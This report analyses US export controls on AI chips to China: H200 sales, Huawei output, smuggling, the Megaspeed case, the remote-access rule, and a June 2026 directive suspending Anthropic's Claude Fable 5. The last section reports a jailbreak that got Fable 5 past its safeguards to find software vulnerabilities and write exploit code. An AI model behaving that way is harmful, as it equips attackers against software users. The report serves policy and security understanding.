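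The Chinese government counted 788 exaflops of computing capacity at 16-bit precision in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, which seems low unless the count leaves out smuggled chips.

### From the A100 to the H200

Nvidia began selling the A100 in China in 2020, and Chinese customers had bought about 200,000 of them before the American notice in late August 2022. The notice covered the A100 and the new H100 and cited the risk of military use, according to a company filing quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales*.

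To comply with the October 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the A800 and the H800 (the chip DeepSeek used), which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 120,000 of each before BIS restricted both in October 2023. The two chips were almost as useful as the originals, so the new rule set much stricter limits on processing speed.

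Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's calculating speed but very fast memory. The company sold about 1.5 million of them in China before the Commerce Department required a licence in April 2025. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, supported the requirement, arguing that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies could make and that Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on a cluster of H20s big enough to count as a supercomputer under American rules. The government allowed sales to resume in July 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reported. Beijing then restricted imports, and the trade did not recover.

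On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a full-strength chip one generation behind its best, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. His administration argued that such sales would discourage Huawei from trying to catch up (Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025)). In January 2026 BIS began reviewing export licence applications for the chips case by case instead of presuming denial. China could receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers did. Each shipment had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and the government collected its share there as a tariff.

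Beijing did not want to let in many Nvidia chips. In January, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. In March they seemed to relent, and Nvidia restarted production (PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*). By May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia still hadn't delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which was reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

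On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries were negligible even as Washington licensed more buyers (Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August China let in the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

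On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that new American export rules had come out the day before, but Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

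These figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had already sold the 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion in sales would mean it charged at most $4,000 each. At a more realistic $25,000 each, that sum would pay for about 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia hadn't yet booked most of the waiting chips as sales, or the number in Hong Kong is too high.

### Training chips and serving chips

American export rules measure a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second.

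| Chip | Processing power (TPP) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

(The B300 reaches its TPP only with 4-bit numbers, which are usually too coarse for training.)

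Training speed depends mainly on processing power. A chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it on thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time calculating. A training run that takes a month on H200s would take more than six months on the same number of H20s.

Writing an answer is different, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read every weight it uses again for each one. For a single user,

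tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights used

For a model with 50 billion parameters at one byte each, memory bandwidth limits output for a single user to 96 tokens a second on an H200, 80 on an H20 or a 950DT, and 32 on a 950PR. The H20 is nearly as fast as the H200 here. Providers normally answer many users at once, and processing power then matters more because each reading of the weights serves all of them. Even so, ChinaTalk describes the H20, which counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, as arguably better than the H100 for serving models.

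Training and serving have also become less distinct. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, so a chip that is good at serving also speeds up that part of training.

Reading a user's question is more like training, because the chip can process all the words at once. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage and gave it slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT.

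### What limits Huawei

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine lines. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own EUV machines before 2030.

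A factory also has to throw away chips with defects. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips, called the yield, is about

yield ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

so large chips suffer most. Huawei's 2025 model, the 910C, combines two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 cm² each, and the 950 combines two of about 4 cm². With 0.2 defects per cm², an invented figure, the yield rises from 26% to 45%. That was probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller, even though it left less room for computing.

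The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked next to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to mass-produce HBM.

Earlier Ascend chips also performed better because they used foreign parts. A teardown found that the 910C contained silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Moolenaar predicted in December 2025 that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards once it depended on Chinese factories (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). He seems to have been right about raw speed. A study cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain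 traction as Nvidia struggles* put the 910C close to the H100, whereas the 950 has about half the H100's speed. But the 950 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which many developers now use, and Epoch AI still calls it Huawei's most powerful chip.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, the market research firm IDC counted 2.2 million AI chips shipped in China by Nvidia and 1.65 million by Chinese makers, including 812,000 by Huawei.

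For 2026 Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, with ordinary memory
- 430,000 of the 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 320,000 of the 950DT, three quarters of them with Chinese HBM

Huawei's output for the year equals 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

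Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output by then. This figure is better treated as a minimum than a forecast, because it excludes smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. But even if Huawei had ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, the share would rise only to about 11%.

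Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips in a single fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, chips far apart in Huawei's network share connections that can become congested. Such systems still need a lot of chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

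Software is another weakness. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they never completed a training run. However, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If that is true, Chinese chips can now handle large-scale training when a developer has enough of them.

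### Smuggling into China

Buying a banned chip is legal in China once it is in the country, so dealers can advertise fairly openly. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 such dealers.

American prosecutors have described several routes. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with falsified shipping papers (The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*). In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people in a much larger case involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. An intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, while replicas stood in during inspections. In October 2026, they charged the owner of Earthmade Computer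 over another $300 million worth, much of it allegedly routed through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Neither of the last two cases had led to a conviction by then.

Trade statistics also suggest that servers reach China through Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The *New York Times* traced unlabelled, expensive servers from a Malaysian manufacturer to a Chinese company that supplies universities and state-owned firms (also published in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*). The American non-profit C4ADS could identify only $13.4 million of diverted chips by name in shipping records (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation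 details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*), so such records probably miss most of the trade.

Epoch AI estimated the 660,000 H100-equivalents in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The first method also depends on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected.

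Other estimates are lower. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It builds on work by CNAS, which estimated that 140,000 chips arrived in 2024 but could not rule out a number as low as 20,000 or as high as almost 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate differs from Epoch AI's largely because they disagree on how many of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

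Tighter controls can increase smuggling. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion worth of chips entered China during the three months of the H20 ban in 2025, and that Blackwell chips were the most popular. Some buyers seem to have switched to smuggled Blackwell chips, which are much more powerful than the H20s they could no longer buy legally.

### The argument over selling

David Sacks, who led the Trump administration's AI policy, supported chip sales to China, arguing that they keep Chinese developers on American technology and take customers from Huawei. If Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, he said, "that means we lost". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called giving up the Chinese market a disservice to the United States. Supporters also say that revenue from China pays for American research.

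The argument that Nvidia needs revenue from China to fund its research looks weak at present. China once provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue, but the $2.4 billion it provided in the quarter to October was about 2% of Nvidia's data centre sales, which had more than doubled in a year.

Opponents say that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies asked for even more, 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Washington approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). If all the approved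 chips, H200s and their AMD equivalents, had arrived, they would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

The buyers' behaviour supports the opponents. Chinese developers ordered millions of American chips and bought others from smugglers at a premium, which they wouldn't have done if Huawei could meet their needs. Huawei couldn't fill its existing orders, and it expected to fall short of demand in 2026 even with AI chip revenue rising from $7.5 billion to $12 billion (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, ruled out large exports because of the shortage (Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*). Since Huawei sells every chip it can make, it wouldn't lose sales to an American competitor. The Institute for Progress had made this point about an earlier proposal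 to sell China a Blackwell chip, and added that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips anyway.

Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s is awkward for both sides. It suggests that Chinese officials agree with Sacks that American chips would weaken Huawei in the long run, since they were willing to leave their own developers short of computing power to prevent it. But it also means that the United States can't make China dependent on American chips by offering to sell them. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official, called that hope "a delusion" when Trump announced the policy.

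Sacks's argument could become stronger later. Huawei's software improves when demanding customers use it and report problems, and a developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to use Ascend. Once Chinese factories can make enough memory, Huawei will also have to compete for customers, and American chip sales could then take some of them away. But in 2026, selling more chips would mainly have let Chinese developers train and serve more models.

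Moolenaar proposed a compromise in 2025 that would let American companies sell chips only slightly better than those China can make in quantity. Measured by TPP, the limit would now be somewhat above the Ascend 950's 8,000, which is about half the H200's level. But this would not restrict how many chips a company can buy, and the number of chips China has is as much a problem as their quality. Two million chips at that limit would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 production, so the rule would also need a cap on total sales.

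## Megaspeed and rented computing power abroad

Limits on chip sales achieve less if Chinese companies can rent the same chips outside China. Until November 2026 such rentals seemed legal, and Alibaba and Tencent reportedly spent billions of dollars on them. The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large amounts of Nvidia hardware and had Alibaba as a customer. American officials suspect some of this hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November.

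### Why renting seemed lawful

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether American export controls applied to cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's machines over the internet. BIS (2009) answered that they did not, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It would need a licence only in special cases, for example if it knew that its service would directly assist a missile programme in certain countries. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014).

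The company had described customers who stored data or ran ready-made programs. The same reasoning also applied to a developer that rents thousands of AI chips, even though renting them gives the developer the computing power that the chip controls are supposed to deny it.

According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), the October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered chips that stayed in Malaysia and only did calculations for a Chinese customer. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which might have limited such rentals. Even politicians who wanted to stop them thought they were legal. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that the controls on physical exports did not apply to remote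 access, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration restricts remote access to US AI chips*.

Tencent, for example, rented computing power in Japan. It was the only customer of a data centre near Osaka owned by Datasection, a former marketing company, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. Through a Tokyo intermediary, Tencent had access to much of Datasection's stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips, which Tencent could not have bought for use in China. Datasection said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips.

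The contract also shows the weakness of renting, since Datasection could cancel it if American rules changed. Datasection expected to find other customers within about a week, but Tencent would have had much more trouble finding another 15,000 chips.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Alibaba's connection with Megaspeed goes back to 2022, when Nvidia introduced Alibaba to a businesswoman named Alice Huang before the first chip controls took effect, according to reporting by *The Information* cited in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba was to rent Nvidia hardware from her cloud business. 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up Megaspeed as a Singapore unit in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

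Alibaba set up a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to $474 million in advance that June, according to corporate records described in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit, which such cloud companies normally want before they buy chips. The timing fits that explanation and also suggests that Alibaba's money helped pay for hardware Alibaba couldn't have bought itself.

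In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia to find out why the company was buying so much Nvidia hardware. Some of it was still in boxes, which made officials suspect that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a *New York Times* investigation. Nvidia said there was no evidence that anyone had smuggled its chips to China.

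Unopened boxes are weak evidence of smuggling, since a data centre that is still being fitted out will have some. But they show that nobody was yet using the chips inside remotely.

The *New York Times* put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion in 2025. Bloomberg later counted $4.6 billion from trade records, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. NextShark also reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

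Reuters has since reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that the records include customer deposits, data centre agreements and loans as well as orders, so the total isn't all for hardware. It may also count the same money twice if a customer's deposit paid for an order.

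Two of the largest entries concern Apex: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. Datasection agreed to pay about $54,000 per Blackwell chip, so each system was probably one of Nvidia's racks of 72 chips. If so, and if the two entries don't overlap, they cover about 76,000 chips, which together have more than a fifth of the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. However, nothing published shows how many of these systems Megaspeed received before Nvidia stopped selling to it.

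Apex paid Megaspeed "and other companies" about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and some of these companies pledged assets in return, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The figure comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. Megaspeed's share of the money isn't public.

The evidence that Alibaba arranged to rent computing power from Megaspeed is therefore good, but the evidence for smuggling is much weaker. The internal records don't name the final users of the chips or show any hardware reaching China. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and police in Singapore have also been investigating the company. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls and has hired an American law firm to check this independently.

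### The blacklisting

In November 2026, newspapers reported that American officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China. No court has found that she did, Reuters could not verify the claim, and the Chinese government calls it groundless. She had also had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He resigned on 12 November, and the company reinstated him on 23 November, according to Эксперт's *Reuters раскрыл связанные с чипами Nvidia сделки Megaspeed на $13,3 млрд*.

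The scandal affected policy mainly by drawing attention to how slowly the Commerce Department had acted. The department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 without putting the company on the Entity List, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about this on television on 13 November. House Democrats began examining whether Nvidia had influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the list, and it will normally refuse licences to sell them American technology. It cited a significant risk that they were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users.

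Commerce did not identify a specific violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues. An analyst quoted by Global Times objected that American restrictions increasingly rest on presumed risks rather than proven violations. That is a fair description of this listing. The government might reply that smuggled chips are hard to recover, so waiting for proof would often mean acting too late, but in this case it waited about two years.

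Malaysia's response may hurt Apex more than the listing does. NextShark reports that the country will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Apex's main business with Megaspeed was renting computing power, which a ban on service would stop directly.

### What the remote access rule requires

BIS had released a broader rule on 15 November, effective four days later. The rule came so soon after Jensen Huang's resignation that the scandal may have affected its timing. But it runs to 132 pages, so officials had probably been working on it for much longer.

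The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Apex would be covered even though it is in Singapore, because its parent is Chinese.

Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives such companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of TPP in total. The data centre's operator may need one too. If it starts renting chips it already owns to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for data centres run by American companies.

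Splitting a large rental between two buildings doesn't avoid the limit if they are "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for buildings to count as linked, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS expects a chip supplier to get records of how a data centre that buys its chips screens the companies that use it, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. This puts the burden of checking on Nvidia and the server manufacturers, which have more leverage over a data centre in Malaysia than BIS does.

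The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. This requirement applies no matter who uses the chips, so it targets smuggling as much as renting.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to the covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case.

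The one exception is for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as the recommendations in an online shop or a social media feed. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so ByteDance could presumably rent chips to choose TikTok videos but not to run a chatbot.

### What fits under the limit

An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so

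chips at the limit = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to the covered companies without a licence. According to the National Law Review article, it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300s to exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this limit.

At 400 trillion operations a second each, 757 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. The table shows how long some well-known training runs would take at that rate.

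| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 96 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 126 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about a year |
| Kimi K3 (if it used 33 trillion tokens) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 52 years |

(The figures leave out post-training and failed runs.)

The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip hours, or about eight days on 757 chips. Under the limit, a company could therefore run experiments, do much post-training and even train a good small model, but it could not pre-train a model near the frontier in a reasonable time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months or so, Chinese companies will be able to train better models under the limit each year, though the frontier will presumably advance too.

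757 chips could also run a large model for a fairly small number of customers. Kimi K3 needs about 35 H100s to hold its weights at one byte per parameter, so the chips could hold 21 copies.

A Chinese company could rent 757 chips at each of 13 unconnected data centres, for a total of almost 10,000. It probably couldn't use them to pre-train one model across all the sites, because the chips would have to keep exchanging results, and connecting the sites would presumably make them count as linked data centres. But it could use each site to serve different customers or run separate experiments, so the limit is likely to restrict training much more than serving.

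The rule also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips installed in the United States, because those chips haven't been exported. American cloud providers may still refuse such customers, and the U.S. government could monitor them more easily than it could in Malaysia.

### The effect on Moonshot and other tenants

In early November, before BIS released the rule, CNBC reported that Moonshot wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe (Dobler, 2026, *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for running models but also asked about training clusters. At the time, American law did not seem to prevent a European provider from renting Moonshot the chips.

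If these were B200s, 8,000 of them would have a combined TPP of 288 million, or 24 times the new limit. They could pre-train a model with K3's estimated compute in about five weeks, assuming they were used as efficiently as the H100s above. The rule applies worldwide, so moving to Europe doesn't get around it. Moonshot would need a provider with a licence, or one willing to break the rule.

Moonshot will reportedly release major models every 12 months or more instead of every six, with Kimi K4 perhaps arriving in mid-2027. The forecast is uncertain because it depends on how many licences BIS grants. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so a K4 in mid-2027 would still keep the same interval. The slowdown would show mainly in the intermediate versions, such as K2.6, or in a smaller K4 than Moonshot had planned.

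Alibaba hopes its own chips will make up for the lost rentals in the long run, although it expects its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028. Z.AI has no chip subsidiary like Alibaba's, and the rule may further delay its GLM-5.5 model.

Some tenants may turn to smuggled chips, as buyers seem to have done during the H20 ban in 2025. That would be worse for the United States, which can cut off access to a rented chip in Osaka but not to a smuggled one in Shanghai. However, smuggling would have to grow a great deal to replace orders as large as Apex's, and the licences for the five countries are meant to make smuggling harder.

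The rule also has costs outside China. Global Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that lenders were reassessing loans for data centres and chips in Southeast Asia because the borrowers might lose their Chinese customers.

### Doubts about the law and its enforcement

BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. WilmerHale points out that the rule appears to regulate the service of providing computing power, which BIS had long said was outside its controls. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, Lawler's bill to extend the controls to such services, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

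BIS can argue that it is still regulating chips, since the licence applies to sending them to a data centre or changing what they are used for there. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company bought years ago and hasn't moved. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would provide an exemption from.

BIS also claims that some of the rentals were never legal, and says that companies in violation should report themselves. It reads the October 2023 rule as already requiring a licence to export chips to a data centre if a Chinese company would use more than half of the centre's computing power. A data centre that served only Tencent would be well over that share, although Datasection says the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals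 "contestable", and a company that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have a good case that nobody had warned it.

Nvidia seems to have adopted a similar test shortly before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that earlier in November Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could meet that condition and still exceed the new limit many times over.

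Enforcement depends on knowing who is using the chips. A Chinese developer could rent them through a company whose ownership is hard to trace, and a data centre that wants the business has little reason to check who the customer is. The rule covers indirect access through intermediaries, but BIS still has to detect it. BIS can threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

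The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not enforce the rule enthusiastically, either. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

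The rule's effect will still depend on which licences BIS grants. If it approves most applications from existing data centres, Chinese tenants will keep much of their computing power, but under closer supervision. If it refuses them, someone is likely to challenge the rule in court. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the 90 days run out.

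## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Five months before the rule on rented chips, the US government briefly applied export law to AI models themselves. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

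### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy of the letter Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

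On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

### The legal tools

Most export controls apply to items on a public list. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter was new in that it covered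 every foreigner.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law on which BIS bases its rules. It lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under the second, a BIS regulation, the bureau can require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries.

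The order also applied inside the United States, through the concept of a deemed export. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign. For example, an engineer in California who shows restricted chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa is treated as exporting the designs to India. Lutnick applied the same idea to the use of a model, so a French student in Boston could no longer use Fable 5, and neither could Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been the people best placed to fix whatever worried the government.

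### The stated reasons and the fix

In the letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no evidence for this.

The immediate cause of the controls was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, by then no longer in charge of the administration's AI policy, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch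 for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

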